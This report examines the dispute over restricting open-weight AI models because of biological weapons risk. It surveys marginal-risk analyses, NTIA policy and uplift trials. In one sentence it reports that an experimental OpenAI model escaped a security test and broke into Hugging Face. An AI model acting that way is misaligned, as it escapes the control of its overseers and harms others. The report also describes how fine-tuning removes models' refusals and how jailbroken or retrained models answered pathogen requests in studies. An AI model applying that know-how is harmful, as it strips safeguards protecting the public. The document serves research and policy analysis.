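# Open-weight advocates' objections to restricting AI model releases over biological weapons risk

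## Why biological risk became an argument against releasing model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that it acquires in training and that determine its output for a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves and offer access only through their own or a partner's service. A model is open-weight if its developer posts the weights online for anyone to download. Many people call these models "open source", but Hall points out in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that their developers usually withhold the training data and code.

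Since 2023, some AI developers and officials have argued that the weights of a model able to help someone make a biological weapon should be withheld, or released only after testing or approval. Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the model-hosting company Hugging Face and many open-source researchers object that the danger is overstated or serves to justify closed models and government control over releases. The dispute often merges two questions. One is whether AI adds to biorisk, meaning here the risk that someone uses AI to help cause deliberate harm with a pathogen or toxin. The other is whether publishing weights adds to that risk beyond what closed models and existing technology allow, which researchers call the marginal risk of a release. Someone can believe that AI adds to biorisk without believing that publishing weights increases it further.

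### What publication changes

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that make open-weight models different. The paper has 25 authors from universities, companies and non-profit groups, and its account is the most widely used.

Releasing a model's weights widens access to it, and limits on who may download them are hard to enforce. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and the weights soon circulated well beyond them. Users can also modify the model freely, most importantly by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). They can run it on their own machines, so a hospital or bank doesn't have to send confidential records to an AI company. Skill and hardware still limit who can do this. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes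 that some open-weight models need specialised equipment, while others fit on a personal device.

The remaining two properties cause most of the worry. First, a developer cannot recall published weights. It can take down its own download page, but existing copies keep working and users can pass them on. Second, the developer does not see what people do with the model. Companies that host open models for paying customers know which models they are running, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with them, but nobody monitors use on a private computer. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can cut off a user or tighten a filter the day after a problem comes to light.

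### The case for restriction

Making and spreading a dangerous pathogen takes expertise that few people have, including practical know-how that scientists pick up in the lab and seldom write down. A model that answers follow-up questions and finds the mistake in a failed procedure might supply part of what a novice lacks. This is called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. In 2023, demonstrations of language models giving accurate information about pandemic pathogens brought the idea to policymakers' attention. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, the leading developers, in their own model reports, and the risk teams at the British and American government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled biological attack as credible.

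So far the argument applies equally to closed models, but releasing a model's weights makes its safeguards easier to avoid. A closed developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for suspicious use. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers and are not included in the weights. The trained refusals are included, but fine-tuning can remove them. Paul Scharre, in a 2023 commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, put the cost of modifying a finished model at a few hundred dollars.

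A contagious agent spreads by itself, so one success could kill very many people, and even a small probability weighs heavily. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement *Our position on open-weights models*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the company, which makes the closed Claude models, fears that a capable enough model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly and with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, he argues, as it did with the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. He presents this as a worry about future models, not a measurement of present ones, and wants testing before release to settle the matter.

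### The objectors and their objections

The opponents of restriction have different stakes. Meta built the Llama models, which for a time were the best-known American open-weight family, but it no longer publishes all its models. A 2026 table from the research group Epoch AI lists its Muse Spark model as available only through the company's service. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, which can build on an open model without paying to train one. Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing models, so a limit on releases would limit its core business. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that publishes models such as Pythia largely so that others can study them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had long campaigned for open software on the web before it turned to AI.

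Academic researchers have a more practical reason to object, since much work on how models function and fail requires the weights, and no one can reproduce results from a closed model once the company retires it. They also tend to make a more guarded claim about risk. Kapoor and colleagues, who include staff of Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Mozilla's AI company writing in a personal capacity, argued that the evidence was too thin to establish the marginal risk, not that no risk exists.

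Across these groups, five objections recur:

- What a model can tell a user about dangerous pathogens is already public, in scientific papers and on the web.
- Information is not the main obstacle to an attack, because the hard part is getting the materials and doing the laboratory work.
- Closed models are not a safe alternative, since their weights can leak and users can get round their safeguards.
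- Openness helps defenders, who can inspect the models, adapt them and build protective tools with them.
- Rules on release would entrench a few large companies and leave them to decide what AI may be used for.

These objections are about different questions. If the information is public and the laboratory is the real barrier, then AI of any kind adds little to biorisk, and restricting closed models would be as pointless as restricting open ones. According to the argument about leaks and weak safeguards, AI may be dangerous, but publishing weights doesn't make it much more so. The remaining two objections are about the downsides of restriction, and could be right even if the risk were real.

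A recent example of the argument about defenders comes from cybersecurity. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face. Hall reports that Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and then turned to a Chinese open-weight model. The closed models' safeguards had hindered the victim of the attack. It is much less clear whether the same would hold in a disease outbreak, because a software company can repair a flaw and send out the fix within days, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast.

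### Four policies that the debate runs together

People on both sides speak of "restricting open models" when they have quite different rules in mind.

| Policy | What it requires | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on open weights | Nobody may publish, or in some versions use, the weights of the models it covers | Yes, for the whole category |
| Pre-approval | The developer waits until a government body permits the release | Yes, case by case |
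| Mandatory testing | The developer tests for dangerous abilities before release | Only if the law adds that power |
| Duty to publish safety plans | The developer explains publicly how it assesses and limits risks | No |

Talk of a ban became concrete in July 2026, when some US officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Dozens of technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Amodei did not sign it, but he also opposed such a ban, arguing that would-be attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

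The closest thing to pre-approval in recent American practice applied to closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Opponents of restrictions can cite the episode as evidence that a permission rule can halt a product overnight, while supporters can point out that no one could have switched off weights that people had already downloaded.

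Anthropic asks for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Amodei welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. If the government may block a release after a bad result, mandatory testing amounts to pre-approval for the models that fail; otherwise, it produces information and leaves the decision with the developer. For open models, testing the published version may also reveal little about what the model can do after a user has fine-tuned it.

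The objections apply more strongly to some of these policies than to others. The claims that the information is already public and that laboratory work is the real obstacle are directed at bans and pre-approval, which make sense only if the danger is serious. They are weaker objections to testing, which is one way to find out whether they are correct. The complaint that closed models are leaky applies only to rules that single out open weights. The argument that open weights help defenders counts mainly against bans and long pre-approval delays. The charge of entrenchment, or regulatory capture, applies most to pre-approval and to some extent to costly testing. None of these objections counts for much against a requirement to publish safety plans, apart from a complaint about paperwork.

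### Executive Order 14110

Biological risk entered American policy on open weights through an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) introduced a legal category, the "dual-use foundation model", for models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and were useful in many settings. A model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's first example of such a risk was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its other examples were powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control.

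Two parts of the definition mattered for open models. The phrase about easy modification covered what users might turn a model into, as well as what the developer had released. The definition also included models that came with safeguards against dangerous use, which Scharre attributed to how easily such safeguards can be trained away.

The order required companies developing these models to report to the government, including the results of any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop or use biological weapons. It did not ban publishing weights or require permission to do so. The interim reporting threshold was more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used in training, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The lower threshold covered some biological design tools, which learn from data such as DNA or protein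 sequences rather than mainly from text, and at a far smaller scale than chatbots. The order also called for a framework under which sellers of synthetic DNA would screen purchases. Several objectors think that controls like this, on an attacker's materials, are more effective than controls on models.

Biden ordered a study of open weights. The order said that publishing weights can greatly benefit innovation but that removing a model's safeguards is a serious security risk, and it gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took on the work. Its request for comments in the Federal Register (2024) asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and other sources of information, how long open models take to match closed ones, and whether anyone can regain control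 of weights already in circulation. The NTIA published its report in July 2024.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, focuses on cybersecurity and relies on voluntary cooperation rather than licensing. It encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

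### Who supplies open models in late 2026

When Biden signed the 2023 order, an American rule would have applied to several of the leading publishers of open weights, most notably Meta, but that is no longer true. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far the best open models lagged by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched their scores on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

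Other estimates are similar. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey, gives a lag of two to five months and adds that most of the platform's most popular models are Chinese. The lag in cyber capabilities is somewhat longer, at six to seven months according to the October estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Raschka's figures don't show the gap narrowing steadily, though commentators often describe it as closing. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release. None of these estimates measures biological ability separately, so the lag that matters most for biorisk could be shorter or longer.

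A rule that applied only in the United States would bind Amazon and Meta but leave the strongest open models available. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere. Hedlin argues that an American withdrawal would make matters worse, because the world would then rely on Chinese models with weaker protections. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work and that China would have to take part. The United States does have some influence over Chinese developers. Amodei argues that they depend on American chips and on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and that tighter controls on both would slow them down. Such controls could delay the next capable open model, but they would not affect weights that people have already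 downloaded.

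## What the marginal-risk analyses of 2024 concluded

Kapoor and colleagues, in a paper published in February 2024, and the NTIA, in a report sent to President Biden that July, both examined marginal risk directly. They concluded that nobody had yet gathered enough evidence to say whether open weights are safe.

### The six steps, applied to biology

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their framework from threat modelling, the computer-security practice of listing who might attack a system, how they might do it, and what defences already exist. They applied it to seven published studies, one for each common worry about open models. For biological weapons, they chose a 2023 paper by Anjali Gopal and colleagues, one of the demonstrations that had caught policymakers' attention.

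The first step is to identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. A lone amateur, a terrorist group with a trained biologist, and a state weapons programme pose different problems. Gopal and colleagues received full marks on this step because they defined the threat as untrained people obtaining and creating a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

The study did not discuss the second step, existing risk, which is how likely such a person would be to succeed without any open model. It earned partial credit on the third step, existing defences. It mentioned that few researchers can assemble an influenza virus and that past outbreaks leave some immunity, but it left out the controls on raw materials and on benchtop machines that make DNA. It also did not assess how well any of these defences work.

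The fourth step is to provide evidence of marginal risk. An analyst would have to show that an open model helps an attacker more than the web does, or more than a closed model that the attacker has fine-tuned or jailbroken (tricked into ignoring its safeguards). Kapoor and colleagues found neither comparison in the study by Gopal and colleagues. The fifth step is to assess how easily society could defend itself against any new risk. Gopal and colleagues proposed legal liability and compulsory insurance for developers, but gave no evidence that these would stop a well-resourced attacker. The last step is to state the assumptions and uncertainties. The marginal risk would be higher if fine-tuning could already teach a model to help create novel pathogens, and lower if the web serves an attacker just as well. Gopal and colleagues examined neither possibility.

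That makes one step complete, one partial and four missing. Six of the seven studies had similar gaps. Such a gap means that the study doesn't by itself show that open models increase the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues noted that it doesn't make the study wrong. Gopal and colleagues were also asking about the weights of future models, for which nobody could yet have run the comparison in step four.

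The framework does not always favour openness. When its designers applied it to two other kinds of misuse, they judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically but considerable for making sexual images of people without their consent. They did no such analysis for biological weapons, which the paper covers only with a review of one earlier study and a footnote. The footnote cites two early experiments that found no significant gain over internet access, and adds that information may not be the main barrier. This supports little more than the claim that the case for restriction was incomplete in early 2024.

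Some of the authors' employers had a stake in the answer, and two of them, Meta and Hugging Face, cited the paper to the government a month later. But the appendix gives a reason for every score, so readers can check the scores against the studies.

### Marginal risk as a subtraction

The word "marginal" can make a risk sound small, but here it only means a difference:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without the release

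If risk means the yearly probability of a successful attack multiplied by the number of people it would kill, a very small difference in probability can still matter a great deal. Suppose, as a purely hypothetical example, that a successful attack would kill ten million people.

| Situation (invented figures) | Yearly chance of a successful attack | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| No capable AI model exists | 0.100% | 10,000 |
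| Capable models exist, all closed | 0.108% | 10,800 |
| The weights of one are public | 0.110% | 11,000 |

Publishing the weights raises the probability by 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 50,000. Nobody could detect a change that small from records of past attacks, but it amounts to 200 expected deaths a year.

The result also depends on which row is the baseline. Compared with a world without capable AI, the open model appears to cause 1,000 expected deaths, but closed models alone would have caused 800 of them. If the closed models' safeguards were worthless, the second row would match the third, so AI would add 1,000 expected deaths and publishing the weights would add none. Objectors describe this situation when they argue that closed models are no safer.

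The same arithmetic can also overstate the risk, because with a large enough death toll, almost any guess at the probability produces an alarming number. If the difficulty of laboratory work is what stops attackers, the true increase in probability may be close to zero, however severe a pandemic would be. The table also omits benefits, such as vaccine research that an open model might speed up. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to trade benefits against risks, so it can't determine by itself whether a model should be released. The framework also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

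### What companies and biosecurity experts told the NTIA

The NTIA received 332 comments in the spring of 2024. Commenters generally agreed that marginal risk was the right thing to measure but disagreed about what followed from it.

Meta urged the agency to assess the "differential" risk of open models. It argued that closed models "create an illusion of security" because hackers or insiders can steal the weights, and after a leak only the developer knows the model well enough to limit the damage. Meta also cited former US export controls on encryption in early web browsers. The government later withdrew many of these controls and came to prefer open encryption tools, some of which were more secure. Meta wanted federal agencies to develop common standards for testing all models, open or closed, and to keep limits on open releases to a minimum. It thought it was too early to require any particular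 test.

The paper's worked example of marginal risk was phishing. A fraudulent email does harm only if someone acts on it, so spam filters and stronger logins help regardless of who or what wrote the message. The biological counterpart would be checks on orders for DNA and laboratory supplies, which would also work whichever model an attacker had used. But phishing happens constantly and defenders learn from each failure, while they have no such experience with engineered pandemics.

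Meta made two concessions that matter more for biology than for email. It said it knew of no way to regain control of published weights that a determined, well-resourced actor could not overcome, and it acknowledged that the developer of an open model cannot issue patches as a software company does. Outside researchers who find a weakness can therefore help improve the next version, but not the copies already in circulation. Meta did not argue that every model should be open. It had restricted access to Audiobox, a speech-generating model, because of worries about voice impersonation, and it had hired outside specialists to help test future models for chemical and biological risks.

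Hugging Face's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration Request for Comments* asked for open-weight models to be compared with non-AI systems as well as closed models. Most usefully, it set out three conditions that must all hold for open weights to be riskier than access through a developer's service. The attacker must need a kind of fine-tuning that the service does not offer, the service must be able to recognise malicious use automatically, and its safeguards must withstand simple evasion. Where the last two conditions fail, the closed developer wouldn't have stopped the attacker either.

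These conditions can be tested, but in 2024 it was still an open question whether they held for biology. Misuse is hard to detect automatically because a vaccine laboratory and a terrorist could ask the same question about growing a virus. But an attacker might well want to train a model on specialised virology data, and a closed developer could refuse to allow that. Hugging Face did not pursue the biological case. It ranked non-consensual sexual imagery as the most serious and pressing risk, opposed legal thresholds based on a single number such as computing power, and recommended starting with voluntary reporting.

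The fullest biological argument on the other side came from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on pandemics and biological weapons. Its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* accepted the marginal-risk approach, and accepted that small early studies had found no statistically significant advantage for language models over search engines in planning an attack. The center doubted that this would last, arguing that the abilities of current models are a poor guide to those of models a few years away. It also argued that nobody had yet tested a language model purposely trained on virology papers or measured what biological design tools might add. Laboratory skill was becoming less of a barrier too, because researchers can now pay to use automated laboratories remotely.

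Their best example is Evo, an open model with seven billion parameters that can design DNA, RNA and proteins. As a precaution, its developers had excluded from the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes plants and animals, including humans. Less than a month after the release, someone had fine-tuned Evo on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which do infect humans. The episode was harmless, because these viruses are not known to cause disease and gene therapists use them as carriers. But it showed that leaving out dangerous data may not be a lasting safeguard once a model is published, because anyone with suitable data can put it back for far less than the cost of training the original model.

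The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted the government to prepare narrow export controls for models that could substantially help someone revive an extinct pandemic virus or create a new one, but to impose them only if such models appeared. It shared some of Meta's caution about precedent, calling past attempts to control open software a cautionary tale. By the spring of 2024, the centre and the companies disagreed mainly about how far to prepare for models that did not exist yet.

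### What the NTIA found

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) states that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons compared with what was already on the internet. This statement strongly favored the objectors, but the evidence behind it was thin. The agency's only note to it offers a possible exception, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Nearby, the agency cites an experiment by the research institute RAND, but calls the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines "unclear".

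The agency also thought that getting the information might be less of a barrier than physically making the weapon. This supports the objectors' point about laboratory work, though the wording is tentative and the passage also covers chemical and nuclear weapons.

Both findings were about the models of mid-2024, and the NTIA named changes that could overturn them, including training on confidential or carefully selected weapons-related data and a large improvement in multi-step reasoning. That improvement has since taken place. The agency treated biological design tools as a separate concern because they might generate new information, while language models mostly provide existing information. Many of these tools were too small to meet the executive order's definition, but the agency wanted officials to consider them regardless of size.

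### "Not now" rather than "never"

The NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time". The agency found the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions or to conclude "that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". It listed limits on access to models among the actions the government should stay ready to take.

It proposed a cycle instead of restrictions. The government would first collect evidence through research, audits and criteria for which models need testing before their weights are published. It would then compare the evidence with thresholds set in advance for each risk. If a model crossed a threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, officials could restrict the weights or choose another measure, such as tighter control of physical materials.

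An appendix shows how this might work for weapons. Its sample grid is based on how much training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to buy. If the person would need a doctorate and the suppliers are heavily regulated, the government does nothing. If someone with a master's degree could do it with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, officials should consider restricting either the model or the materials. If an average person could do it even though the suppliers are heavily regulated, the only option in the grid is to restrict models. The NTIA presented the grid as an illustration, not as policy, but it would have had no reason to draw one up if it had ruled out restrictions.

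The NTIA's plan relied on early warning. Closed models usually reach a new ability first, so officials could test those and use the time before open models caught up, which the agency called the "policymaking runway". One commenter put that lag at six months to a year, and another at about a year and a half. The methods differ, but Raschka's estimate for December 2026 is only about three months, which leaves very little time to test a closed model for biological abilities, agree on what the results mean and issue a rule. The NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks, so its advice to wait made sense only if someone then built that capacity.

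### Who has to prove what

The two analyses put most of the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Kapoor and colleagues wanted policymakers to consider further measures once research had reduced the uncertainty and shown that the marginal risk was significant. The NTIA called for "significant evidence of risk" before any limit on access. This rule is reasonable for most products, because a regulator who acts too late can still order a recall.

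The main weakness of marginal-risk analysis is that nobody can recall published weights, whereas a government can lift a delay that proves mistaken. The NTIA observed that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the release that the restriction should have prevented. Johns Hopkins proposed planning for any danger that had a reasonable probability of appearing. Amodei's call for mandatory testing goes further, since developers would have to produce evidence before release.

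A developer can never prove that a model is harmless, since it can't foresee everything that users might train the model to do. A law that required such proof would in effect be a ban. The effects of delay also can't always be reversed. The NTIA warned that restrictions could push researchers and investment into other countries and slow down safety research, including the work that would show how dangerous open models are. Stoica's 2026 objection that malicious actors could turn to foreign models applies to any American rule.

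The burden could be shared. A developer could be responsible for running biological tests before release and disclosing the results, and the government for showing why those results justify a block. That would answer the complaint about proving a negative, but not Stoica's objection. It is close to what the NTIA had in mind when it proposed criteria for testing before release.

### A baseline that moves

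The other weakness is the choice of baseline. In assessing any policy that would limit access to weights, the NTIA counted only the risk that a new model adds to that of open models already in circulation. This reasoning is sound up to a point, because blocking a new model achieves little if an equally capable one is already on thousands of computers.

Under this rule, though, a series of releases can add more risk in total than would be allowed from a single release. In the invented example, publishing one model's weights added 200 expected deaths a year. Suppose the government blocks any release that adds more than 500, and ten developers publish models one after another, each slightly more capable than the last. If each release adds 200 to the previous total, all ten are allowed, and together they add 2,000. The baseline moves in a similar way in Stoica's argument about foreign developers,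 since every capable model published in China makes the next American one look less significant.

Both analyses contain part of an answer. The NTIA cautioned that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to publish another. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical baselines as well as with the present, so an analyst could keep using a fixed baseline, such as the open models available in July 2024. The right baseline depends on the decision. Officials should compare a particular release with the models people can already download if they want to learn what blocking it would achieve. They need a fixed baseline to decide whether open models as a whole have become too dangerous, or how much to spend on DNA screening and vaccines.

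## What experiments and model tests show

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues and the NTIA asked for comparisons that hardly anyone had run. Researchers have since run several, but most test whether people do better at biological tasks with AI than without it, usually with closed models. Far fewer test what publishing the weights adds, and two of the most detailed assessments come from companies that were about to release their models' weights.

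### The missing control group

In a 2023 hackathon study by Gopal and colleagues, participants pretended to want the 1918 influenza virus and put openly malicious requests to Meta's original Llama 2 and a copy modified to no longer refuse. The original usually refused. The researchers judged that the modified copy gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed.

Open-source writers soon objected. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn pointed out that the study had no internet-only comparison group, and Kapoor and colleagues made the same point a few months later. This is a fair criticism of the study as evidence of uplift, but it doesn't affect the other result, that a modified open model answered requests the original refused.

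A RAND study published in January 2024 randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, which means that a gap at least that large would appear about 64% of the time even if the models made no difference. But 15 teams are enough to detect only a large effect. The models also dated from the summer of 2023, and they sometimes refused to help. OpenAI's study of GPT-4, also published in January 2024, tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students and found small gains that were not statistically significant.

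### Anthropic's trial of May 2025

Sixteen months later, Anthropic got a different result. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the company gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported in its system card, a document describing the models' tests, that people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and people using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

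Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards and called the decision precautionary. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards as making misuse harder and protecting the model's weights from theft. Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background who tried to make biological weapons, but it did not say that the model had crossed a danger threshold.

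With groups this small, one or two unusually good plans can shift an average considerably, and nobody checked whether any plan would work. The models were also about two years newer than those in RAND's trial and, unlike them, did not refuse requests, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better models and how much from the missing safeguards. The distinction matters for open weights because users can modify an open model to remove its refusals.

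### Eight weeks in a laboratory

All of these studies graded written answers or plans. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, tested whether AI helps people do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, which had 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' misuse filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instruction on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

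The researchers had decided in advance that the main measure would be how many people completed the three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks: forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks: actual result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Growing cells, one of the three core tasks: actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

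The wet-lab trial is the best evidence the objectors have. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts of its result from 77 people, including biosecurity and virology experts. The result surprised most of the experts, and several lowered their estimates of current risk, according to an account by one of the trial's authors published by the AI evaluation group METR (2026).

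However, so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A very large benefit from those models is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one remains plausible.

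Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials or combine the separate tasks into one project, which made their work easier in some ways than an attacker's would be. But they also couldn't ask anyone for help, study at home or continue after eight weeks, and these limits made it harder.

### Why paper and laboratory results differ

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written and computer-based problems. Novices with AI, including several of the models used in the Active Site trial, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. Because the two studies used the same generation of models, the difference in their results must come mostly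 from the tasks and the users.

One explanation is that experts have already framed the test questions in clear technical language, whereas a novice in the lab has to work out what to ask and then recognise a wrong answer. The models on their own often outscored the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best answers the models could give. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like.

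Many objectors would add that the real obstacle is practical know-how, or tacit knowledge. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) complicate this explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Working for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio with RAND researchers, they re-examined the chat transcripts and lab notebooks from one task. Participants had to choose their materials and method before starting the bench work, and this choice requires no manual skill. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, which made hands-on work look like the bottleneck. However, many of the 56 had requested several options at once, and only 29 people used a workable combination in their last attempt.

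Among the 29 people who chose correctly, the success rate at the bench was 41% rather than 21%. That may overstate the rate for novices in general, since those who chose correctly may also have been the most able. Still, the models often gave wrong advice, which developers can fix. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

Their SecureBio colleagues Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision but needs years of experience to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The Active Site results support part of this, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells,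 which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But only five people in that group completed the core tasks in eight weeks, so basic skills were not enough for most of them to finish.

Results from written planning exercises also vary. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a large planning trial with non-experts, most of whom needed at least one relevant college course to qualify. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which participants had used a model. The trial confirmed a material benefit only for radiological weapons, not for biological ones. The contrast with Anthropic's result could come from the models, the participants or the threshold for calling a benefit material, all of which differ across the published studies.

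Most of the trials tested novices, who may not be the most worrying users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 biologists who had doctorates, Anthropic reported an average score of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone. None of the plans was fully viable. A laboratory trial with experts would be more informative, but METR expects such trials to be much harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit.

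### How quickly a trial goes out of date

Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and the results appeared six months after the last session. AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases, to check whether quicker tests are still reliable.

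The quicker tests were reassuring when models scored below human experts, but by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, so developers have had to devise harder tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one from November 2026 that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself. The Active Site trial could not have measured this, because a person did all the work.

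### What gpt-oss added

OpenAI examined whether open release adds to the risk before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what a skilled attacker could make the larger model do. They assumed a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and trained the model to stop refusing requests and to score as high as possible on biology. This answered a common criticism that developers of open models safety-test only the version they publish.

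The retrained model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. It generally scored higher than the other open models, though often by a small margin. On most tests, at least one existing open model already came close to gpt-oss as released. In separate tests with SecureBio, the retrained model scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and OpenAI released it.

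The choice of comparisons affected that conclusion in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could already do with them. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was. But they also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as an upper estimate of what someone could extract from o3 by bypassing its safeguards. If those safeguards stopped even some attackers, gpt-oss added more risk than the comparison suggests.

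### Beam and its "Limited" rating

In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited", meaning that it does not materially help attackers more than defenders or widen the threat beyond what comparable open-weight models pose. The company compared Beam with twelve other open models.

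| Test | Beam's score | Beam's rank among 13 | Human expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 48.5% | 8th | 33% |
| Advanced biology problems | 37.9% | 8th | 14% |
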